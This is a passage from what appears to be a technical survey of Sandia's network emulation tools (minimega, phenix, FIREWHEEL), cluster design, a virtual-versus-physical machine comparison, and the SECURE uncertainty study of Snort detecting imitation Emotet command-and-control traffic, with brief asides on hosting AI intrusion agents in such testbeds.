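Two `qos` lines are needed because minimega limits only the traffic that a machine receives. The first slows what monitor downloads and the second slows what it sends. minimega also cannot combine a speed limit with added delay or packet loss on the same connection, according to Sandia National Laboratories' command reference, *minimega API* (2026). To emulate a slow satellite link, an experimenter would need an extra router, with the speed limit on one hop and the delay on the next.

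The `cc` commands go to miniccc, a small agent program that the builder installs in each disk image. Here it tries to open a web connection from desk1 and reports whether it succeeded. A second test on a blocked port should fail. On KVM machines, miniccc can communicate through a virtual serial port instead of the network, which keeps these instructions out of the recorded traffic.

Taking the office down requires three lines:

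```
capture pcap delete vm gate
file get outside.pcap
clear namespace acme1
```

The first two stop the recording and fetch it from whichever node hosted the router. The last one kills the machines and removes their networks.

### Resetting and copying the office

By default, minimega uses disk snapshots, saving each machine's changes in a temporary file instead of writing to the original disk image. This lets six desktops share one copy of Windows. Anything an intruder installs is deleted with the machine, so the next run starts clean.

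Sometimes it is better to restart from a point where the desktops have already booted and their users have logged in. Minimega's first command for this, described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Module 50*, should work for machines running entirely from memory but not for machines with disks. The current version has a newer command, `ns save`, which stores the memory and disks of every machine in an experiment. However, the command reference does not mention freezing all the machines at the same instant, which Sandia's Staghorn tool does. If the web server's saved state is two seconds older than a desktop's, a connection between them may break when they resume.

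To make a second office, the user saves all the commands except the first line in a file, creates a namespace called acme2 and runs the file there. A namespace is a separate set of machines, settings and network names. OFFICE in acme1 and OFFICE in acme2 get different VLAN numbers, which keeps the two offices apart. Minimega has about 4,000 VLAN numbers and each office uses three, so about 1,300 copies can run at once. Tunnels between nodes could let experiments reuse the numbers, but *Module 50* notes that minimega did not yet support this. According to Sandia's 2016 slides, tunnels reduce performance by about 30 per cent.

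Namespaces separate the offices' traffic, but the offices still share hardware. Two copies on one node compete for the same processors, and turning on memory sharing (the KSM feature from MegaWin) affects every namespace on the node. The scheduler also tends to spread similar desktops across several nodes, which leaves less duplicate memory on each node to share. Sandia designed namespaces for "cooperating users" rather than for something like an AI intrusion agent.

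When minimega runs commands from a file, it stops at a command it doesn't recognise but continues if a valid command fails. If one desktop failed to launch, the rest of the script would still run, although the failure would appear in the scheduler's count.

### What outside users found difficult

*Case Studies in Experiment Design on a minimega Based Network Emulation Testbed* (Kocoloski, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed account from outside Sandia. Most of the team worked at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, although three were from Sandia. They used minimega on DETER, a shared testbed for security research, to evaluate three prototypes for DARPA, the US defence research agency. One mapped networks, one identified types of traffic and one prioritised important traffic.

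The team at first found minimega intuitive and mature, but they had difficulty when they needed to define many different networks quickly. Minimega's commands describe machines, and two machines are linked only if they list the same network name. In one of the team's small examples, with eight computers and three routers, one router's description had to list five networks. If someone mistyped a name, minimega would create a new network instead of reporting an error. The team wrote a layer on top of minimega in which `connect_vms h0 c0` joins two machines and the software generates the network names.

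They also lost packets. A switch locates a machine by recording which port its packets arrive on. If a machine's replies travel by another route, the switch never records its location and sends everything addressed to it out of every port. The traffic-priority prototype caused another problem by redirecting packets so that one hardware address seemed to move around. The team fixed both problems by programming the switches with the correct destinations in advance. An ordinary office network like ACME's would probably never have these problems, but a test of unusual network equipment might.

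Some of minimega's traffic generators relied on an internet connection that the testbed did not provide, so the team supplied stored content instead. The team praised the disk snapshots, which kept its many members from accidentally corrupting shared images. One person made all permanent changes.

The team completed nearly 800 runs in about three weeks, or roughly 38 a day, which is good evidence that minimega can support repeated experiments at a useful pace. More than 500 of the runs tested the traffic identifier on 26 mixtures of applications. The team doesn't report how many runs failed to start or how much results varied between identical runs.

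### What phenix adds

Phenix solves some of the same problems by describing an experiment in files instead of minimega commands. Sandia National Laboratories (2021) describes it as a layer on top of minimega that manages the network, applications and scenario of each experiment. Sandia developed it for SCEPTRE, its emulation of industrial control systems, but it also works for ordinary networks.

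According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Workflow*, an experiment starts with a topology file, which lists the virtual machines, their addresses and their connections. An optional scenario file lists what should happen on that network. ACME could have one topology file and two scenario files, such as one for a normal working day and one for the same day with a port scan. Keeping the topology and scenarios in separate files makes it harder to change the network by accident when changing the attack.

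The scenario can call applications, programs that modify the experiment. Phenix runs each application at several stages: when it configures the experiment, just before and just after the machines start, while they are running, and during clean-up. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *phēnix Apps*, the application receives the name of the stage and a full description of the experiment, and returns the description with its changes. Programmers can write an application in any language that can read and write JSON. An application for ACME could place different documents on each desktop before the machines start, then collect their logs at the end.

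SCORCH, short for scenario orchestration, is the part of phenix that manages repeated runs. The user lists components, such as one that starts a recording and one that launches an attack, and specifies which to call when a run is set up, started, stopped and cleaned up. SCORCH can then loop through the list a set number of times inside a running experiment, so anything one run leaves on a disk is still there for the next unless a component removes it. This is adequate for repeating a measurement of network speed, but if an intruder installs software and changes passwords, the experimenter would have to restore the machines between runs.

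### What FIREWHEEL adds

FIREWHEEL grew out of the defence research organisation's request for more than 100,000 Windows and Linux machines. Gabert also lists fast set-up and large-scale data analysis among the original requirements. In the largest test in Gabert's slides, FIREWHEEL used 96 nodes to boot 72,000 Linux machines, arranged as a copy of the Sprint backbone network, in 15 minutes, and waited until all the routers had settled on their routes. The nodes already had local copies of the disk images.

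The test ran 750 machines per node, or about 47 per processor core, with about 175 megabytes of memory per machine. At that density, 100,000 machines would need 134 nodes, 14 more than Gabert's example cluster had. The test included no Windows machines, which need far more memory. It showed that FIREWHEEL could build and connect a network close to the required size, but not that it met the full requirement.

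FIREWHEEL works from a graph rather than a list of machines, with points representing devices and lines representing connections. Users build the graph from reusable pieces called model components. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *FIREWHEEL Experiments*, these can contain devices and connections, disk images, files that change a machine after it boots, and a schedule for applying those files. One component might build ACME's office, a second add name servers to any network, and a third make monitor scan the firewall 60 seconds into the run. Because the components are programs, they can generate 50 offices as easily as one.

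Gabert's team used FIREWHEEL to study I2P, a network that hides the location of websites and that some malware authors had adopted for their control servers. They installed the real I2P software on emulated Linux desktops and recorded its internal behaviour. In the emulation, a single corrupted entry in I2P's directory did not break the whole network, although this had been suspected. The team also identified a likely cause of an anomaly on the real network the year before. Both findings depend on crudely simulated users, who mainly browsed a single website in an endless loop, and Gabert warns that such results can be artifacts of the model.

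FIREWHEEL and minimega were once partly competing tools. In 2017 they managed networks differently, and installing both on one node could cause conflicts. FIREWHEEL now launches most experiments through minimega, according to its release page, Sandia National Laboratories' *FIREWHEEL*. The page also lists research that used FIREWHEEL, including a 2024 training environment for autonomous cyber defence agents.

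### Licences and releases

All three tools are publicly available. Minimega uses version 3 of the GNU General Public License (Sandia National Laboratories, *minimega*, 2024). This licence lets anyone use and change the program, but those who distribute a changed version must share its source code on the same terms. Phenix and FIREWHEEL each come with a separate licence file.

Minimega now seems stable and slow to change. Its project page, Sandia National Laboratories' *What is minimega?*, lists version 2.9, from January 2024, as the latest release, and the command reference that Sandia regenerated in January 2026 still covers that version. FIREWHEEL has changed faster. Sandia's official software record, *FIREWHEEL*, lists version 2.7, and by May 2026 the software had reached version 2.11.0.

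Phenix is also under active development. Its repository had 636 recorded changes by May 2026, and building it requires a version of the Go programming language released in 2025. Sandia National Laboratories' *phēnix* recommends installing it from a container image, whose web interface does not require a login by default. Because that interface controls the whole experiment, it is safer to require a login before hosting an AI intrusion agent.

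### Copying a live network

All these tools need an accurate description of the network, and obtaining one for a real organisation can be the hardest part. Design documents are often out of date because engineers replace devices, change settings and add connections without recording them. *Automated Discovery for Emulytics* (Crussell, Fritz and Urias, 2020) describes tools that build the description from data collected on the network.

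Small programs called parsers read each type of data, such as router settings, recorded traffic or the results of a port scan, and add what they find to a shared graph. If recorded traffic shows that the computer at 10.0.0.1 visits a certain web server, the parser adds a note to that computer's entry in the graph, or creates an entry if there isn't one. Another program, minemiter, then uses templates to turn the graph into minimega commands. One template might turn every computer marked "Windows" into a Windows virtual machine, and another might turn everything else into a Linux container. A user can make a detailed or a simple model from the same graph by changing the templates.

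In 2016, the team tried this on SCinet, the temporary network that engineers build for the annual Supercomputing conference. They started with the settings of its five routers, which came from four manufacturers, and linked routers that had addresses in the same range. They found the other devices in the logs of the servers that assign network addresses. These logs were much smaller than the terabytes of recorded traffic, and writing and running a parser took only a few hours. The logs listed 9,525 devices. Judging by their names, at least 2,100 were Android devices, 1,900 were iPhones, 500 were iPads and 71 ran Windows.

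Minemiter produced more than 128,000 minimega commands. They took just over 14 minutes to run and launched 8,416 containers on 10 nodes, about ten every second. The team left out another 1,109 devices, nearly 12 per cent of the total, because they had the same address or name as another device. Most were probably real devices, since two visitors can use the same address on different days and many phones keep the same factory-set name.

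The model had bigger gaps than this. It replaced the roughly 4,500 phones and tablets with generic Linux containers that had fixed addresses, so an intruder scanning the copy would find almost nothing that resembled the original. The logs would not include devices that never asked for an address, which is common for servers. The copy also ran every device in the logs at once, even though the logs covered a period of time. Crussell and colleagues left out the routers' VLAN settings and people's activity on the network.

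Other sources of data can also be incomplete or wrong. Firewalls can block port scans, and some industrial devices don't respond to them. Traceroute, which lists the routers along a path, can show one router with two addresses as two routers. When recorded traffic contained contradictions about a device, the tools dropped that device. Researchers can measure such errors in an emulation because they know its true layout. Kocoloski and colleagues tested the network-mapping prototype this way. It correctly traced paths through several test networks but did not detect when routers were splitting traffic between two equally good routes.

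The SCinet team checked their model by comparing pictures of the emulated network, the graph and the conference's own diagrams. They acknowledge that claims about the real network would need a more rigorous comparison, but argue that many uses would not, such as testing a firewall placed between two groups of devices. Their argument is reasonable for tests that depend only on the number of devices and how they connect. For studying an intrusion, the SCinet model is limited in the same way as the MegaWin desktops, because it contains nothing for an intruder to find.

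### The hardware underneath

For nearly a decade, Sandia's teams built their own small clusters, which became crowded as more people ran experiments. *A Reference Architecture for Emulytics Clusters* (Floren, Friesen and colleagues, 2017) sets out a standard design for a shared cluster. In *Carnac for Emulytics (HPC Annual Report V.1.0)*, Lacy, Ulmer and Friesen describe Carnac, at the California site, as the first cluster that Sandia built for different groups to share.

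Each node in the reference design has 512 gigabytes of memory, two Intel Xeon processors and a solid-state drive of 400 to 1,000 gigabytes for temporary files. Floren and colleagues prioritized memory because it usually runs out first, and preferred more processor cores to faster ones.

Every node connects to three networks. The experiment network runs at 100 gigabits per second and carries only the emulated traffic. Its one central switch can handle all the nodes at full speed. Nodes load their operating systems over a second network, at 10 gigabits per second, when they start. The third, at 1 gigabit per second, lets administrators restart nodes and check their temperature. Without this separation, starting one user's nodes could slow down another user's experiment.

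The nodes keep no operating system on their drives but load one over the network into memory, so a restart returns them to a known state. A reservation program called igor gives each user a group of nodes for a fixed period and starts the user's chosen operating system on them. Emulation experiments often involve people, who need to know when to turn up, so reservations suit them better than the usual supercomputer practice of queuing jobs until there is room. In 2017, users still had to launch each experiment by hand once their time began. Automatic launching and collection of results were listed as future work.

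On suitable switches, igor also adds a second VLAN number to each reservation's traffic. Two users can then both use VLAN 101 without interfering with each other, and each has the full set of about 4,000 numbers. The limit of roughly 1,300 ACME offices therefore applies to each reservation, not to the whole cluster.

Memory would run out much sooner. The ten machines in the example have 32 gigabytes in total, so one node could hold at most 16 offices without memory sharing. Those offices would have 256 virtual processors, or eight per core on a node with 32 real cores, which is probably too many once the desktops are busy. Memory sharing would make room for more offices but leave even less processor time for each.

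## Comparing physical and virtual machines under the same web workload

An emulated office runs the same programs as a real one, but on imitated processors, disks and network cards. Around 2016, a Sandia team began an LDRD project to measure how much the imitation changes the results. In *Virtually the Same*, Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019) gave a pair of physical machines and a pair of virtual ones the same simple job, then compared the application, the operating system and the network traffic. Earlier research had shown that virtual machines have slower network connections, so the team looked for differences in behaviour rather than speed.

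### One web page, requested over and over

In each run, ApacheBench, a program on one machine, repeatedly requested the same web page from a server on the other. The run ended after 90 seconds or 500,000 requests. The page was 500 bytes, 1 megabyte or 16 megabytes, and ten client threads made requests in parallel. The team chose this workload because most of the more complex workloads they test also consist mainly of requests and replies. No request depends on an earlier one, so the machines should keep repeating the same steps.

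The physical machines had network links of 1 and 10 gigabits per second. The virtual machines ran on two separate nodes, and minimega limited their connections to the same speeds. Each virtual machine had 8 virtual processors, 2 gigabytes of memory and one of two virtual network cards. The first, e1000, imitates a real card, so a guest can use that card's ordinary driver. The second, virtio, is designed specifically for virtual machines, to move data with less work. Minimega uses e1000 by default, so every KVM machine in the ACME script would have an e1000 card.

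The team ran each combination of machine, link speed and page size ten times, for a total of 180 runs in the main comparison. All the machines had the same Linux kernel and very few background programs, but the physical tests ran on older nodes with 12 processor cores, while the virtual machines ran on newer nodes with 32 slightly faster cores. Any difference between their results therefore combines the effects of virtualisation and newer hardware.

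These are the averages at 1 gigabit per second:

| Measure | Page size | Physical | e1000 | virtio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 500 bytes | 14,420 | 6,476 | 13,590 |
| | 1 MB | 112 | 113 | 113 |
| | 16 MB | 6.97 | 7.05 | 7.09 |
| Read calls per request | 500 bytes | 1.34 | 2.95 | 1.75 |
| | 1 MB | 547 | 395 | 325 |
| | 16 MB | 8,346 | 5,955 | 5,072 |
| Recorded packets per request | 500 bytes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
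| | 1 MB | 67.7 | 105.7 | 77.3 |
| | 16 MB | 834 | 1,527 | 1,087 |
| Jitter (milliseconds) | 500 bytes | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| | 1 MB | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| | 16 MB | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Crussell and colleagues counted two averages as close if they differed by no more than 10 per cent, a threshold they called arbitrary. By that rule, virtio was close to the physical machines in 9 of 18 comparisons and e1000 in 4. The 18 comparisons are the 12 in the table and 6 more at 10 gigabits per second.

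### Throughput

For the two larger pages at 1 gigabit per second, all three kinds of machine performed within 2 per cent of one another. This is weak evidence that the machines are equivalent, because the link was nearly full. Sending 112 one-megabyte pages a second takes about 900 megabits per second, so a much faster computer would have done no better. The small page and the faster link are harder tests.

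Virtio did fairly well compared with the physical machines. It was 6 per cent slower for small pages on the slower link. On the faster link it was 4 per cent faster for small pages, but 8 per cent slower for 1-megabyte pages and 11 per cent slower for 16-megabyte pages. The e1000 card reached less than half the physical machines' rate for small pages on the slower link, and only about a quarter of it for large pages on the faster link.

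The team found one cause in the traffic recordings. In many e1000 runs, all connections stopped for 13 seconds or a multiple of that. The client had acknowledged the data, but the server acted as if it had received no acknowledgement. The kernel had logged several resets of the network card after the queue of outgoing packets timed out, and the team traced the problem to a known bug.

It is unclear whether the bug explains the whole slowdown. The server would have to stall nearly four times, for 13 seconds each, to lose 55 per cent of a 90-second run. The original paper refers to numerous affected runs, but *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds*, a follow-up by Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues published six months later, mentions only a small subset. The team planned to discard such runs in future but did not publish averages without them.

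Recording packets also distorted the comparison. On the physical machines, the recording program competed with the web software for processor time, whereas minimega recorded the virtual machines' packets from outside them, on the node. With small pages, recording slowed the physical machines by up to 13 per cent and the virtual machines using virtio by about 5 per cent.

When the team repeated some of the tests without recording, virtio did worse against the physical machines. Its shortfall grew from 6 to 13 per cent for small pages at 1 gigabit per second, and from 11 to 30 per cent for 16-megabyte pages at 10 gigabits per second. Its advantage for small pages at 10 gigabits per second became a 4 per cent shortfall. The team had suspected that this advantage came from the tool that limited the virtual machines' speed, but a simpler explanation is that recording slowed the physical machines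 more. Their conclusion that the virtual testbed was "reasonably close" to the physical one therefore depends partly on how they measured performance.

### The order of system calls

Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as reading data from the network. The team recorded every system call on each machine. The server sent the same number of bytes per request in every case, as expected, but the machines needed different numbers of read calls to receive them. At 1 gigabit per second, the physical machines made 547 read calls for a 1-megabyte page, and the virtual machines using virtio made 325.

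At 10 gigabits per second, the physical machines needed only 260 calls and virtio needed 276. The physical machines used a different network card and driver for the faster link. Switching between the physical links changed the count more than replacing the physical machine with a virtual one. On this measure, an emulation can match only the behaviour of a particular card, not physical behaviour in general.

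To compare the order of the calls, the team represented each run as a Markov chain, a diagram in which each point is a type of call and each arrow gives the probability that one call follows another. Their example is a program that searches a file line by line. After opening the file, the program reads a line with probability 0.99 or stops with an error. After each line, it either reads another, with probability 0.75, or finds the search target and closes the file, with probability 0.25. The probability of the sequence open, read, read, close is 0.99 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

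The team did this for 500-byte pages at 1 gigabit per second with a single client thread. After they removed very rare arrows, the clients' diagrams had the same arrows on all three kinds of machine, with nearly identical probabilities. The servers' diagrams differed in up to 22 per cent of their arrows.

They next traced the calls from each run through diagrams built from ten physical runs, looking for steps with no matching arrow. They found 32 such steps in 100 tracings of physical runs, and 26 each for virtual runs with e1000 and virtio. They found none when they skipped the first million calls of each run. Physical runs therefore differed from one another at least as much as from virtual runs, and only while the programs were starting up.

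A final measure, the probability of a whole run, was much less useful. The e1000 runs were about 10^5,531 times more probable than the physical runs, and the virtio runs were about 10^33,288 times less probable. These ratios are enormous because the probability of a run is a product of two million probabilities. Per call, the differences are roughly 0.6 and 4 per cent.

It also makes little sense that the e1000 runs fit the physical diagram better than the physical runs did. A run can score high by repeating the most likely step, even if typical runs don't behave that way. In the file example, a search that keeps reading lines scores well, although the average search reads only four. The team suspected the problem was that the diagrams accounted for only one previous call. When they used pairs of calls instead, the physical runs scored higher than the e1000 runs, but so many tracings failed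 that few were left to average.

In the follow-up, Crussell and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They treated each loop of repeated reads or checks for new data as a single step, which made many of the sequences identical. The programs were doing the same things in the same order but receiving their data in different-sized pieces.

### How the driver changes the packets

The size of the pieces depends on the network card and its driver. An ordinary Ethernet packet holds about 1,460 bytes of a web page, so a 1-megabyte page needs about 700 packets. The recordings contain only 68 packets per page on the physical machines, 77 with virtio and 106 with e1000, so most of the recorded packets must have been several real packets bundled together.

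The bundles come from a technique called offloading. Cutting data into packets takes processor time, so the operating system can pass large blocks to the network card to cut up. Linux kernel documentation's *Segmentation Offloads* describes this and the reverse process, in which the receiving computer merges packets back into larger blocks. Recording software often captures the data before it is cut or after it is merged. In one example from the Wireshark mailing list, recordings of a file transfer showed packets of up to 64 kilobytes at the sender and about 2 to 16 kilobytes at the receiver.

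Drivers differ in how they offload this work, and Crussell and colleagues concluded that these differences caused the variation in both packet counts and read calls. They also acknowledged that their comparison was flawed because they had recorded physical traffic inside the machine that ran the workload, but virtual traffic on the node outside it, which hid some of the changes made by the virtual card. Part of the gap in packet counts may therefore come from where they recorded the traffic.

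Experimenters can turn offloading off, but this makes e1000 much slower. Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2017) reported results from an earlier 60-second version of the test in their slides for *Virtually the Same*. A single e1000 client completed 914 transactions with offloading and 282 without it, while virtio completed 916 either way. The physical machines barely changed, completing 879 with offloading and 883 without it.

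The virtio card had the more realistic throughput, but e1000 was closer to the physical machine on jitter, the variation in how long packets take to arrive. Jitter with e1000 was within about 20 per cent of the physical level, while jitter with virtio was only about 40 to 60 per cent of that level. The team could not measure the delay itself because they did not synchronise the two machines' clocks.

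### Which experiments this affects

Merged packets are a serious problem for intrusion detection. According to *Packet Capture*, part of the manual for the open-source detector Suricata, they break rules that match on packet size and disrupt connection tracking, so users need to turn merging off. The project blog of another detector, Snort (2016), describes a test that failed about three times in four on live traffic. The network card had merged two packets into one of 1,900 bytes, and Snort had cut off the end. An experimenter who saw this in an emulated network might blame the detection rule. Virtio cards with offloading turned off would be safer for testing a detector at ACME.

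Even then, virtio's low jitter could make a detector that looks for timing patterns seem more accurate than it would be on a real network, where the patterns would be less clean. Kocoloski and colleagues suggest giving a virtual machine direct access to a physical network card when even minor jitter matters. They cite *Virtually the Same* as evidence that most application and operating-system behaviour is similar in virtual and physical environments. But the traffic identifier they tested recognises applications from simple packet statistics, and the two environments differ most in those statistics, so its accuracy in emulation may not carry over to a physical network.

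Results that depend only on what the software does are much safer. For example, whether a stolen password opens ACME's mail server depends on the password and the server's settings, not on how the network card splits the reply. The same is true of many steps an AI intrusion agent would take. But a 13-second stall could change the result, because a port scanner could wrongly report the silence as a firewall and the agent might give up on a server it could have reached. Trials with a time limit also depend on speed. An agent copying large files over a fast internal link might run out of time with e1000 and succeed with virtio.

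### Limits and later runs

The study used one client and one server, both running Linux, with no routers between them and no other virtual machines sharing their nodes. The results may not apply to Windows desktops, which have different network drivers. The workload was also unusually insensitive to small timing differences, because ApacheBench requests the same page regardless of earlier replies. An intruder chooses each step based on the last reply, so a small difference in timing could lead to different steps in two runs.

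The follow-up was much larger but used the same kind of workload. The team ran more than 10,000 experiments, up to 16 at a time, on three clusters and processed over half a petabyte of data. This many runs exposed faults that a handful had not. A rare bug in minimega's packet recording crashed the program, and some containers left their file systems attached to the node after finishing. Sysdig, the tool that recorded system calls, lost data without warning when many containers were running. Trials of AI agents would need checks for all of these faults.

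Most measures varied so little between replicates that the team doubted whether this type of work needs many replicates. That applies to a fixed job on a quiet node, and an AI agent would add variation. The team also warned that with thousands of runs, a 0.1 per cent change in delay can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

Not all later comparisons included physical machines. In *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds* (2021), Tarman, Rollins and colleagues repeated a Sandia port-scanning experiment at Texas A&M University, but both testbeds were virtual.

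Crussell's team had also begun to study crowded nodes by running up to 80 client-server pairs on the same hardware. In the preliminary results, performance fell sooner than they expected as they added pairs. But in some runs with two or four pairs, each pair was faster than a single pair running alone.

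## Measuring uncertainty in SECURE's command-and-control study

Even a faithful emulation gives uncertain results if its inputs are uncertain. Its builders may not know how much traffic an infected computer sends or how often harmless traffic sets off a detector. Two runs with identical settings can also give different results. Researchers on Sandia's SECURE project, which ended in 2021, adapted methods from physics and engineering to measure these uncertainties and tested them on an emulated malware infection.

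### The project and its workflow

*SECURE* (Pinar, Benz and colleagues, 2019) aimed to give people who make high-consequence decisions about computer security the kind of evidence that computational science provides in other fields, such as nuclear stockpile assessment.

Three teams worked on the project. The Emulytics team built emulated networks and mathematical models of them. The second team worked on uncertainty quantification, which measures how uncertain inputs and run-to-run variation affect the results. The third worked on adversarial optimisation, which calculates the worst attack on a system and the defence that best limits it.

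In the final report, Pinar and colleagues recommend a workflow of seven steps:

1. Ask a specific question and name the statistic that will answer it, such as an average or the chance of more than ten alerts.
2. Choose the kind of model, given the accuracy, scale and number of runs needed.
3. Build it.
4. Validate it against a more faithful model or an independent one.
5. Choose the input settings and the number of replicates, then run the experiment.
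6. Analyse the results, and go back to step 3 if they are orders of magnitude away from the benchmark.
7. Document the methods and raw data so that others can repeat the work.

For step 5, an experimenter with up to five inputs, each with two or three possible values, can run every combination. Swiler, Geraci and colleagues ran every combination in *Uncertainty Quantification in Cyber Emulation* (2019) for an amplification attack on a name server, like the one Gabert described. They used three link speeds, five processor core counts, four memory sizes, and logging on or off, for a total of 120 combinations. Logging and the number of cores had the largest effects.

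Inputs that can take any value in a range have to be sampled. Pinar and colleagues recommend at least ten samples per input, so a study with 12 inputs needs at least 120 settings. The workflow gives no rule for the number of replicates at each setting.

Dakota, an open-source Sandia program, automates much of this. It chooses the settings, passes each one to the model and collects the outputs for analysis. Dakota needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can run an emulated network the same way it runs an engineering simulation. SECURE's researchers connected Dakota to SCORCH, which configured each experiment and stored the results.

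### Imitation Emotet traffic and a real detector

The study considered an electricity company with malware on its office network. The malware contacts its command-and-control (C2) server over the internet, and the company runs the intrusion detector Snort on traffic entering and leaving the network. The team wanted to know how quickly Snort would detect the C2 channel and what most affected its performance.

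The researchers based the malicious traffic on Emotet, which first appeared in 2014 as malware aimed at bank customers and later infected more than a million computers. They used a Python program, rather than Emotet itself, to send packets with the structure and timing of Emotet's messages. Another Python program sent harmless background traffic from a client to a server. According to *SECURE Overview* (Pinar, 2021), the emulation needed only four virtual machines because a single machine generated the traffic of all the infected workstations. The emulation ran the real Snort program with real rules for detecting Emotet.

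Those rules look for a signature, a pattern that appears in some of Emotet's packets. Harmless packets occasionally contain it too, which causes false alerts. In practice a person also has to notice the alerts and recognise what they mean. The team left out this human step and counted the malware as detected once Snort had raised at least ten alerts.

The probability of detection within 16 seconds was 0.565 when Snort could keep up with the traffic and 0.372 when it was overwhelmed and dropped packets. The team used both figures in a larger model of an attack on a power grid.

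### A Poisson model of the alerts

The emulation runs in real time, so the team also wrote a much faster mathematical model of Snort's alerts. It treats packets as arriving at random at a fixed average rate, like the false alerts in the ACME example. As long as Snort keeps up, the average number of alerts per second is

λ = msd + bfd′

where m and b are the numbers of malicious and benign packets per second, s and f are the fractions of each that contain the signature, and d and d′ are the fractions of those that Snort catches.

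Suppose the infected machines send 20 packets a second, of which 2.5 per cent contain the signature, and other traffic is 1,000 packets a second, of which 0.01 per cent contain it by accident. If Snort catches 95 per cent of signatures, the average alert rate λ is 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.57 a second. Snort then raises an average of about 9.1 alerts in 16 seconds. The probability of exactly k alerts in t seconds is e^(−λt)(λt)^k/k!, and summing this over all k of ten or more gives a 43 per cent chance of detection.

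The model also gives Snort a limited capacity. Ten workstations that each send 100 packets a second, at 200 bytes per packet, produce 200,000 bytes a second. If Snort can process only 100,000 bytes a second, its memory fills up and about half the packets then pass uninspected, including malicious ones. The number of alerts therefore levels off over time in the stressed scenario.

The same formula shows how much the detection probabilities depend on the threshold of ten alerts. A Poisson count averaging 10.2 has about a 56.5 per cent chance of reaching ten, and one averaging 8.7 has about a 37.2 per cent chance. Losing 15 per cent of the alerts could therefore account for the whole difference between the two scenarios. With a threshold of five, the same averages would give detection probabilities of 97 and 93 per cent, so the dropped packets would have little effect on detection.

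The team calibrated the model on some emulation runs and tested it on others. In the later journal paper, *Experimental Validation of a Command and Control Traffic Detection Model*, most of the model's estimates fell within 95 per cent confidence intervals around the emulated averages, whether or not Snort was overloaded.

Pinar and colleagues also compared the full spread of results with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the distributions were the same. In their example, the p-value stayed above 0.1 at every time step, so the test found no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the match between the averages, because the test can miss real differences when there are few runs.

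The emulation's traffic programs put the signature into packets with a set probability, which is also what the formula assumes. The agreement between the emulation and the formula is good evidence that Snort handles such traffic as the formula predicts, but it does not show that real Emotet traffic, in which signatures might come in clusters, would produce the same number of alerts.

### Why identical runs gave different results

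Pinar and colleagues attribute the disagreement between identical runs to small differences in timing and to the state of the node and its virtual machines. *MultiFidelity UQ sampling for Stochastic Simulations* (Geraci, Swiler and Debusschere, 2021) adds background traffic as another source. Random variation in the traffic could by itself explain much of the disagreement. If the number of alerts followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, its standard deviation would be √10, or about 3.2, so two runs would often differ by several alerts even on flawless hardware.

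To reduce this noise, the team emulated each of 40 settings ten times and averaged each setting's results. The 400 runs took 18 hours, or 162 seconds per run, so the 162-second run time they quote is for one replicate. A setting with ten replicates took 27 minutes.

Geraci and colleagues work out how the remaining noise affects the final estimate, the average number of alerts over all settings. The variance of that estimate is

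(V + σ²/K) / N

where N is the number of settings, K is the number of replicates at each, V is the variance between settings, and σ² is the average variance between replicates at the same setting. More replicates shrink only the second term, whereas more settings shrink both.

For a fixed number of runs, trying more settings therefore gives a more precise estimate of the overall average than repeating the same ones. The study's input ranges imply that V was roughly 7 and σ² roughly 4 after ten seconds. With 40 settings and ten replicates of each, the variance of the estimate is (7 + 0.4)/40, or 0.185. With 400 settings and one run each, it would be 11/400, or about 0.028, nearly seven times smaller. The replicates were still useful for other purposes, such as comparing the emulation with the mathematical model at one setting.

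An overloaded node could also have distorted the results. Snort's virtual machine drops packets when it gets too little processor time, but it also drops them in the stressed scenario, so overloading would have been easy to miss. To check for it, the team ran several copies of the experiment on one node. Pinar reported in August 2021 that up to 25 copies had not overloaded the node, although two supposedly identical nodes gave different results. The final report, published a month later, describes nodes as oversubscribed at 20 and 40 copies. Neither document explains the discrepancy, but both are consistent with ten copies being safe.

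### Which inputs mattered

The model had 12 uncertain inputs, too many to explore thoroughly by emulation. The team first used the mathematical model alone to find the important ones, with a method called polynomial chaos expansion. (The name has nothing to do with chaotic systems.) The method approximates the output Q, here the number of alerts, by a sum of polynomials:

Q ≈ c₀ + c₁Ψ₁ + c₂Ψ₂ + …

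Each Ψ is a polynomial in one or more inputs, and the analyst finds the coefficients c by fitting the sum to a sample of model runs. The analyst chooses the polynomials to suit the inputs' probability distributions, so that each Ψ has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and no two are correlated. The variance of Q is then the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding c₀.

This makes it easy to divide the variance among the inputs. Suppose there are two inputs, and the coefficients are 3 for a term in the first, 1 for a term in the second, and 1 for a term that combines them. The total variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. The first input alone accounts for 9/11 of it, or 82 per cent, the second alone for 9 per cent, and their combination for the other 9 per cent.

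The team fitted third-order polynomials to 3,000 samples from the mathematical model. A full third-order polynomial in 12 inputs has 455 coefficients, so the team had between six and seven samples per coefficient. Emulating 3,000 settings with ten replicates would have taken 56 days.

These were the main results for alerts in the first five seconds:

| Input | Range | Share of variation in all alerts | Share of variation in false alerts |
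|---|---|---|---|
| Infected workstations | 0–10 | 87% | 0% |
| Malicious packets per infected workstation | 4–10 per second | 5% | 0% |
| Malicious packets with the signature | 10–20% | 3% | 0% |
| Benign packets per workstation | 5–100 per second | 1% | 20% |
| Benign packets with the signature | 0.001–0.1% | 0% | 51% |
| Snort's capacity | 100,000–1,000,000 bytes per second | 1% | 1% |

Each of the other six inputs accounted for 1 per cent or less. The shares for false alerts add up to only 72 per cent because the two benign inputs multiply each other, so extra traffic causes more false alerts when a larger fraction of it contains the signature.

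The fraction of benign packets with the signature had the largest effect on false alerts but was one of the least certain inputs. The team found no published values and relied on expert judgement for its range, which spans a factor of 100. Measuring this fraction on a real office network would probably improve the false-alert estimates more than a better emulation would.

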